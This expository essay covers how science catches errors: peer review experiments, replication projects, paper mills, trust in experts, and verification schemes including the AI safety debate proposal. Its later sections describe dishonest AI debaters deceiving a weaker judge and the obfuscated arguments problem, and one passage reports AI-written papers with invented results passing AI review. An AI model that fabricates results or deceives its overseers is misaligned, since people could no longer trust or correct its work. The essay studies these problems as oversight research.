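In a 2015 study, Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero examined editors' decisions by tracking 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to referees.

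Missing all 14 is less damning than it sounds, because the journals had room for only a small share of what they received. If they had chosen 8 percent of the 808 at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The papers they accepted did better overall than those they rejected, so their judgment had some value, but it failed to pick out the most influential papers. Rejection also harmed these authors much less than it harmed Waterston, since they could send their manuscripts elsewhere.

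### When a star scientist dies

Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They then compared growth in the subfields where these researchers had worked with growth in similar subfields whose elite researchers were still alive.

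After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 percent on average. Many of the additional authors came from other subfields, drew on different literature and wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars, while alive, had used their influence over grants and journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leader. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's close collaborators could limit access to money or journals.

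Barber described scientists who rejected finished work, but here much of the work may never have been started, and case histories cannot record papers that people decided not to write. The study does not show that the stars were wrong or that the newcomers were right. Earlier researchers tested Planck's remark against major changes of theory and found little evidence that established scientists accept them more slowly than novices do, so Pauling's refusal to accept quasicrystals may be less typical than it seems. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organized differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or particle physics, where they are very large.

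### Why citations do not measure truth

All of these studies except the surveys use citations as a sign of importance. Scientists cite a paper because it is useful, famous or convenient, and sometimes to attack it. A recipe for graphite oxide can receive more citations than a deep theorem. Schön's papers received many citations while other laboratories were failing to reproduce his results.

False results may even be cited more than true ones. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers tested in three large replication projects and found that those that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. Only 12 percent of the citations made after a failed replication was published acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting. Citation records are therefore better evidence of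 whether a community used a paper than of whether it was right, because even a long run of citations does not show that anyone checked the results.

### Retractions and organized fraud

Retractions seem a more direct measure of false acceptance, since journals withdraw only papers they no longer stand behind. In 2012, Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall examined 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and the life sciences. They attributed 67 percent to misconduct, including plagiarism and duplicate publication, and only 21 percent to honest error. The next year, they reported that retraction took about 33 months on average. Schön and Hwang were exposed sooner, probably because so many people were trying to use their results.

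Retraction records don't show that most wrong papers are fraudulent, because journals seldom retract a paper when a later experiment contradicts it. Honest errors more often lead to a correction, a rival paper or nothing at all. Retraction also depends on somebody complaining and an editor acting, so the number of retractions in a year can be a poor guide to when scientists cheated. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, then a record, but about 8,000 of them came from a single publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers that had passed through corrupted peer review.

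Most of the best-known frauds came from one person or laboratory making spectacular claims. In 2025, Reese Richardson and colleagues described fraud by companies known as paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced and often fabricated papers. Brokers place these papers in journals with the help of cooperative editors. At *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30 percent of those later retracted.

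Richardson's team estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions double only about every 3.3 years. If both rates continued for a decade, suspected papers would increase about a hundredfold and retractions about eightfold. The estimate for suspected papers depends on how investigators identify them, but the gap would remain even if that estimate were considerably wrong. Most of these papers make dull claims, which are enough for buyers who need a publication but not a discovery that others will use. The dullness also protects the papers, as it protected Stapel.

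### Large replication projects

Replication projects choose published studies by a rule and repeat them whether or not anyone doubted the results. In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration reported its repeats of 100 studies from three journals. The main result was statistically significant in 97 of the original studies, but only 36 percent of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction.

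More recent projects have found similar problems elsewhere. In 2025 a network of Brazilian laboratories reported the results of repeating several dozen biomedical experiments. Between 15 and 45 percent of the repeats succeeded, depending on how success was defined. SCORE, a project on the social and behavioral sciences that reported in 2026, tested 274 claims from 164 papers and got a statistically significant result in the original direction for about half of the papers. The effects were typically less than half as large as in the originals.

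These failures are far too common for bad luck to explain most of them, especially in SCORE, which generally used samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size. Any single failure, though, may be due to bad luck or an unnoticed difference in conditions. In recent years journals have retracted only about one paper in 500. Although that figure and the replication rates cover different mixtures of fields, the gap between them shows that journals retract only a small share of unreliable papers.

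N-rays and cold fusion attracted dozens of attempted repeats within months, but most of the claims in these replication projects had been in print for years before anyone organized a direct test. The tests were often hard to arrange. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50 by 2021. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough in its paper for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors, and about a third of those authors gave little or no help.

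## What experiments on reviewers show

When a published result fails to replicate, the record doesn't show what its referees overlooked. Experimenters can learn more by controlling what reviewers see. They have planted errors in manuscripts, sent the same paper to two committees, and changed the name on the title page.

### Planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight deliberate weaknesses into a manuscript and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Some reviewers knew who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports, but neither condition changed how many weaknesses they found.

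Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. The experimenters inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer during the study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers participated for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30 percent.

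The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomization. In a trial with this flaw, patients were not really assigned to treatments by chance, so the groups may have differed from the start, which can ruin the trial. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, but fewer than 40 percent of the others did.

Journals often use several reviewers, but as with several experts checking one proof, this helps only if they miss different errors.

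These counts may slightly understate reviewers' ability to find errors, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. Every manuscript in the trials was faulty, so the trials could measure only how often reviewers miss errors, not how often they object to something correct.

The reviewers in the 2008 analysis came from a trial of reviewer training described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Some attended a workshop, some received a self-taught package and some got no training. According to ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found more major errors at first, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded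 that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof contains an error. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and their answers differed substantially. Those who accepted it usually did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. They differed over how much a proof may leave unstated. Length and unfamiliar ideas can't explain the disagreement, since everyone could follow the argument.

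### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26 percent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203, or 23 percent.

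To judge these figures we need to know how often two lotteries would disagree. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 percent of the papers on average. If they had drawn the winners at random, one would have accepted a paper that the other rejected with probability

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.351

The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, within the range that Geist and colleagues found for conferences in theoretical computer science. It slightly overstates the agreement, because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the calculation counts these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27 percent of the papers.

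The committees agreed mainly about which papers to reject. When one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15 percent of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Much of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In another 45 percent, the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7 percent, the reviewer thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. The organizers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted,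 because they judged each to have a fatal flaw.

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the part shared by all reviewers of the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. Seven years later, accepted papers' scores had no detectable relation to their citation counts, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones, though citations measure attention better than quality.

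Duplicating reviews takes a lot of work, so *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at another conference, ICLR, with a statistical model of its decisions. With three reviewers per paper, the model's simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones did at NeurIPS in 2021.

More agreement would not necessarily mean better judgment. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references.

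### Close experts and novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers' knowledge of a subject affects their evaluations. They used a competition for research proposals on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, some from the field and some from outside it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Authors and evaluators did not know each other's names. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

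Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that matched their own work more closely, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant evaluators. They think experts see more of what could go wrong. Rivalry seems a less likely explanation, because a rival would have most reason to mark down the very closest proposals, and scores did not drop suddenly there.

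The choice of evaluators strongly affected the ranking. Counting only the closest experts' scores moved a proposal by about 32 places on average, compared with an average difference of about 50 places between two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. When everyone's scores are averaged, a proposal can lose because it happened to draw evaluators who understood it.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of the proposals, although a little novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical papers. The lower scores fit Wang and colleagues' finding that unusual papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals.

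The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for each proposal's topic, its author's record and how it was written. After these adjustments, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, but the unadjusted difference was only a quarter of a point, small enough to be chance. Nobody knows which of the 150 ideas would have worked, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts were perceptive or too severe.

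### A famous name

A modern experiment resembles Barber's story about Lord Rayleigh, whose paper looked like a crank's until the committee learned who had written it. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two of its own authors, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent reports.

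In the main comparison the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

It can be reasonable to give some weight to an author's record. Hardy trusted formulas he could not prove partly because Ramanujan had been right about others. But Huber and colleagues also asked reviewers whether the data supported the paper's conclusions. Reviewers could judge this from the manuscript, yet they answered more favorably when they saw Smith's name. Many of them let the author's reputation shape what was supposed to be an independent opinion of the paper.

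Godlee and colleagues had found that hiding names made no difference to how many errors reviewers detected. The two results are compatible, because a name can change how seriously a reviewer takes a weakness without changing whether the reviewer notices it. Hiding names therefore makes reviews fairer but not more careful. It also works poorly when it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals that encouraged anonymity and found that prominent authors were less likely to choose it.

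Mathematicians like to think that a proof stands on its own. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, showed mathematicians several arguments, with or without the author's name, and asked how persuasive they were on a scale from 0 to 100. One, by Timothy Gowers, argues that a million sevens in a row must occur somewhere in the digits of π, because the digits seem to behave as if they were random. Another, by J. E. Littlewood, consists of a picture. The third is a complete proof by George Pólya about the area under a curve. These are the average ratings from 71 mathematicians at American universities:

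| Argument | Author hidden | Author named |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers, informal argument | 27.8 | 40.0 |
| Littlewood, picture | 39.8 | 63.5 |
| Pólya, full proof | 78.7 | 78.7 |

Two larger experiments used a textbook proof instead of Pólya's and found the same pattern. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name matters only when the reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. Pólya's proof takes less than a page, and a mathematician who has followed it does not need to know who wrote it. If Inglis and Mejia-Ramos are right, names should matter a great deal when a proof is too long or too strange to follow. They did not test this, but Voevodsky's experience with his own false lemma suggests that it is true.

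### Betting on replications

Reviewers may know more than they write in their reports. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) set up markets in which psychologists could bet on studies that the Open Science Collaboration was about to repeat. Each contract paid $1 if the study replicated and nothing if it failed.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a study replicates costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the study has an even chance of replicating expects to receive 50 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 10 percent sells. If the price settles at 30 cents, it implies a 30 percent chance that the study will replicate. A single outcome cannot prove the forecast wrong, but of ten studies at that price, about three should replicate.

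Of the 41 studies with results, 16 replicated. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that a study would replicate, and a price below 50 cents as a prediction that it would not, the market was right about 29 of the 41, or 71 percent. But predicting that every study would fail to replicate would have been right 61 percent of the time. Prices were also too high, averaging about 55 cents when 39 percent of the studies replicated.

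Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) got a more impressive result with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen of them (62 percent) replicated, close to the 63 percent implied by the average market price, and the market correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes. A simple survey of the traders also predicted the outcomes well, so the betting may not have been essential.

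All of these studies had passed peer review. Referees judge whether a paper is good enough to publish, and seldom have to estimate how likely the result is to replicate. Journals could easily ask them for that estimate. A market can help people choose which claims to test, but it cannot replace the tests, because settling the bets requires a replication. It would have been little use for the abc conjecture, where the two sides could not agree on what would count as an answer.

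### AI as a reviewer

In early 2025, AI was still poor at finding errors in papers, although it can read a whole paper in minutes and, unlike the referees of the Kepler proof, does not get tired. Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of these errors, and only 6 percent of the problems it flagged matched one of them. Some of the other problems may have been real, because the test counted only errors that somebody had already reported.

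Federico Bianchi and colleagues avoided that problem later the same year by having experts examine the complaints directly. Their checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published AI papers. The experts confirmed 263 of 316 reported mistakes (83 percent), most of them minor. By 2026, AI agents were also finding errors that specialists had missed for decades, such as Walter's false step in the classification of finite simple groups.

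Other experiments used AI to help human reviewers. At ICLR in 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews and had an AI system send the reviewers private suggestions, for example to make a vague criticism specific. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reports. The organizers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave every paper under full review one clearly labeled AI review. The system wrote nearly 23,000 of them in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy, though these ratings are opinions and don't establish whether the criticisms were right.

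Fengqing Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers with invented results and gave them to AI reviewers. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so an editor who read only the scores would have missed those concerns. Adding more AI reviewers may not help, because copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

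### What the experiments leave out

The reviewers in these experiments had little time. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers without training spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. By contrast, the LANA group studied Mochizuki's proof for more than a year, and mathematicians took over three years to write out Perelman's. The *BMJ* reviewers also could not question the authors as Katz questioned Wiles, and an experiment that ends when the report arrives leaves out later readers who try to use the result. The low detection rates therefore show what reviewers find with the attention most papers get, but they are weak evidence of what a determined group can find in two years.

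Experimenters can plant only errors they already understand. The *BMJ* errors were standard mistakes of method, and even LIGO's secret signal had a shape that theory predicted. Before 1982, nobody could have planted the assumption that every ordered solid has a repeating structure, because crystallographers did not know it was wrong. Son and colleagues came closer to real conditions by using errors that the original referees had missed, but someone still had to find those errors before they could be used.

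## Theory of how a weaker judge can rely on a stronger expert

The experimenters who planted errors in manuscripts knew where the errors were, but reviewers usually don't, and they may know less than the author about every part of a claim. Philosophers have asked when such a reviewer can reasonably believe an expert. Computer scientists have proved that, for some kinds of claim, a weak judge can catch a much more powerful liar.

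### Why scientists believe what they have not checked

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes the work behind a 1983 paper in which 99 physicists measured how readily high-energy light produces charmed particles, which decay almost at once. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the right kind. Many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number.

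Hardwig, a philosopher, argues that nobody could know such a result without relying on other people. He says a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having any of the expert's evidence or being able to understand it. He thinks it is rational to believe the expert in that situation, because the layperson's own investigation would be much worse. If this is right, either people can know things for which they have no evidence themselves, or only the community as a whole knows them. In a 1991 paper he called this trust at least partly blind.

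The difficulty is recognizing who is an expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson who asks good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking other experts helps, but then the layperson has to rely on them.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, replies that scientists can rely on colleagues without trusting them. Even the best baseball hitters fail more often than they succeed, so a manager puts a hitter in the lineup without expecting him to get a hit. Similarly, a scientist can use a colleague's result while believing only that the colleague is competent and is trying to get it right. This is a sensible attitude toward a result like Schön's before anyone has repeated it, but Machery's account still requires the scientist to find real signs of competence and good intentions.

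### Five sources of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five sources of evidence, all of which have weaknesses.

A novice comparing two experts' *arguments* cannot judge most of the premises or how well they support the conclusion, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence of greater expertise, though a practiced debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

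*Agreement by other experts* may add little, because those experts may all have taken their opinion from the same person. *Appraisals by other experts* include degrees and professional ratings. Examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners already accept, so a credential is weak evidence that the field itself is sound.

An expert's *interests and biases* are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But both experts may have something to gain, and a novice can hardly detect a bias that everyone in a field shares.

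Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Suppose an astronomer predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can check the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day by looking up. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can infer that they have special knowledge without learning their methods. But novices can seldom get a suitable record. A juror, for example, cannot investigate the witnesses. Records can also mislead, as de Branges's did when he announced a correct proof after several wrong ones.

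### When ten endorsements count as one

Hardwig held that an expert's word is evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not evidence for the claim itself. Other philosophers have objected that if experts are more likely to endorse a claim when it is true than when it is false, their endorsement is evidence for it. Bayes's rule gives the strength of that evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

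The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before anyone endorses it. Each L is the likelihood ratio for one endorsement, which is the probability of that endorsement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Both probabilities take the earlier endorsements into account.

Suppose the prior odds that a claim is true are 1 to 100, and an expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, raising them to 2 to 100. If ten such experts judge independently and all endorse the claim, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 10 to 1 in favor.

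Now suppose that nine of the ten repeat whatever the first one thinks. Once the first has endorsed the claim, the others are certain to endorse it whether or not it is true, so each has a ratio of 1/1 = 1. Goldman points out that the same holds for followers who repeat the first one's opinion only 80 percent of the time, if they are no more likely to do so when it is right. Their ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

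Most real experts fall in between. If the other nine read the first expert's argument and endorse it 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 70 percent when it is false, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 1.14.

| Endorsements | Combined ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2% |
| Ten, all independent | 1,024 | 91% |
| Ten, nine of them copied | 2 | 2% |
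| Ten, nine of them partly independent | 6.7 | 6% |

Two independent experts, with a combined ratio of 4, therefore outweigh a thousand who copy one another. Independent experts may still agree often, because the truth influences them all. The second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert could have caught a mistake the first one missed.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence each other may assume they are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same third person. For example, a novice would have been far too confident if they had counted every seminar that missed Voevodsky's false lemma as an independent check. Someone who follows an expert's view still adds a little evidence if they chose that expert carefully, because they would then be less likely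 to follow one who is often wrong.

### Fields where only experts can recognize experts

Track records are useful only in fields where outsiders can recognize success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field subtle if it has no test whose result an outsider can understand. Particle physics is plausibly subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field a cognitive island if it has no such connection to a field that outsiders can test. He thinks morality and art appreciation are likely examples.

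The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because the people who can recognize them do not need their advice. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice already know something about the subject. If an adviser keeps raising arguments you had not thought of, and you usually change your mind after considering them, you have reason to think the adviser is better than you, even though you are using your own judgment to decide.

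People with poor judgment may choose poor advisers, who make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Two groups with different views will also choose different experts, so they cannot settle a dispute by appealing to an expert both accept. The dispute over the claimed proof of the abc conjecture has had this problem since 2018, because each side thinks the other's experts have misunderstood the proof.

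Nguyen gives number theory as another plausible example of a subtle field, because he could not tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage." Proof assistants have made the field much less subtle. An outsider can now see whether Lean accepts a proof, although an expert still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

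The eclipse in Goldman's example is hard to predict but easy to observe. Computer scientists study a similar difference in mathematical problems, where they can measure the work needed to find an answer and the work needed to check it.

Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, A and B, and reports the result as C. With the ordinary method, multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way to check the result. The judge picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match. Here is an example in which one entry of C is wrong:

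```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

If r is (1, 1), then Br is (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15), and A(Br) is (1×11 + 2×15, 3×11 + 4×15) = (41, 93). But Cr is (41, 94), so the judge knows that C is wrong. Its last entry should be 50. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the judge misses the error. Two of the four possible columns expose the error.

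The chance of missing an error in one round is at most one half. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and every entry of r except the jth is fixed. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. After twenty rounds with new random columns, the chance that a wrong C escapes detection is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

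Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes about a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of Freivalds's test take at most 60 million. Every round uses all the entries, whereas a spot check like the Kepler referees' would probably miss a single wrong entry.

The calculation about experts applies here too. A correct C passes every round and a wrong one passes at most half the time, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 2, like each expert's endorsement in the example. The rounds are independent because the judge draws a new random column for each. Reusing one column twenty times would add no evidence after the first round, just as nineteen people copying one expert add nothing to that expert's endorsement. The judge must also choose the columns after receiving C, because a dishonest claimant who knew them in advance could place errors where the test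 would miss them.

### Questioning a powerful liar

A judge can learn even more by asking questions. In the 1980s computer scientists developed the theory of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying.

Two graphs, or networks of labeled points joined by lines, have the same structure if relabeling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that they have the same structure by supplying the right relabeling. It is harder to show that they differ, because even with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabelings to rule out.

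Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the verifier to test the claim that the graphs differ:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs differ in structure, a powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row. Wood's prism test for N-rays worked in a similar way.

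In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE includes finding the best move in Go if the game has a limited number of turns.

### Debate between two experts

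In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two powerful systems argue against each other before a human judge. Training rewards whichever system wins. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

They illustrate debate with the problem of counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 82,026. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. If the two numbers add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then has to divide that half the same way. After 20 steps they are arguing about a single number. If Alice has counted 91 as a prime, Bob wins by pointing out that it is 7 × 13. The judge only has to do some addition and check one small number.

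Irving and colleagues compare debates of different lengths. With no debaters, the judge can settle only questions they can answer unaided. If one debater, Alice, can offer a solution, the judge can settle any question whose answer is easy to check. If a second debater, Bob, can reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn allows harder questions. If the number of turns may grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that interactive proofs can settle.

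The judge does not need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can settle can be settled by a form of debate in which the number of places the judge consults in the transcript is proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. If the problem becomes a million times larger, its base-2 logarithm increases by about 20.

Goldman's novice can judge a debate only by how well the experts seem to perform. Irving and colleagues' rules require the debaters to keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle it directly. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge never gets the final question wrong. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people, who tend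 to accept bad arguments for things they already believe.

The first experiment used software as the judge and both debaters. The judge saw six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit and had to name the digit. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent when it did not.

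### Obfuscated arguments

Refuting a lie can be much harder than telling it. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that had arisen in experiments with debates and called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to 8,050 into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can refute her by pointing to the range that contains 83, which is a factor. But if Alice makes the same argument about a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of Alice's statements is false, but Bob cannot say which one. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one without a factor and lose the debate.

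*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes forms of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computing time. However, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), they require the debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. For a computer program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code in advance.

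Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask Bob to estimate how likely each statement is to be true, rather than to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns points if she is right, and more the further off the estimate was.

In the example with the huge number, suppose Alice divides the possible factors into four ranges. Bob says that the number is not prime and that each range has a 25 percent chance of containing its smallest factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably does not contain it, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If she divides that range into four, he gives each part a chance of about 6 percent, and in the next round about 1.6 percent. She can gain less each round, and she has already lost points for disagreeing with his correct estimate that the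 number is not prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can avoid losing on average to any dishonest argument. The computing power he needs grows very fast with the number of statements she makes at once, so each round must contain only a few. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every question that comes up and her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each of its parts has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

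Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A long proof is usually much less stable. If each step counts as one part of the argument, a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. The method therefore helps least with proofs like that of the Kepler conjecture. If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the judge will reject the claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept in order to keep the judge from being fooled.

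An earlier version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the coauthors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error.

### Claims that no one can state exactly

These guarantees all require a precise claim, such as "C equals AB" or "these two graphs differ", and an argument that ends in questions the judge can answer correctly. Most scientific claims do not meet these conditions.

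An argument about an experiment eventually depends on what happened in a laboratory. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Two debaters could have narrowed a disagreement about Schön's transistors to a single measurement, but the judge could not have checked it without the data Schön had deleted.

In other disputes, people agree on the facts but not on what follows from them. Geologists in the 1920s disagreed about whether matching fossils were enough to accept continental drift without a mechanism. A judge could not have calculated how much weight to give the fossils or the missing mechanism. Debate also gives little protection against a false assumption that the judge and both debaters share, such as crystallographers' belief before Shechtman that all crystals were periodic.

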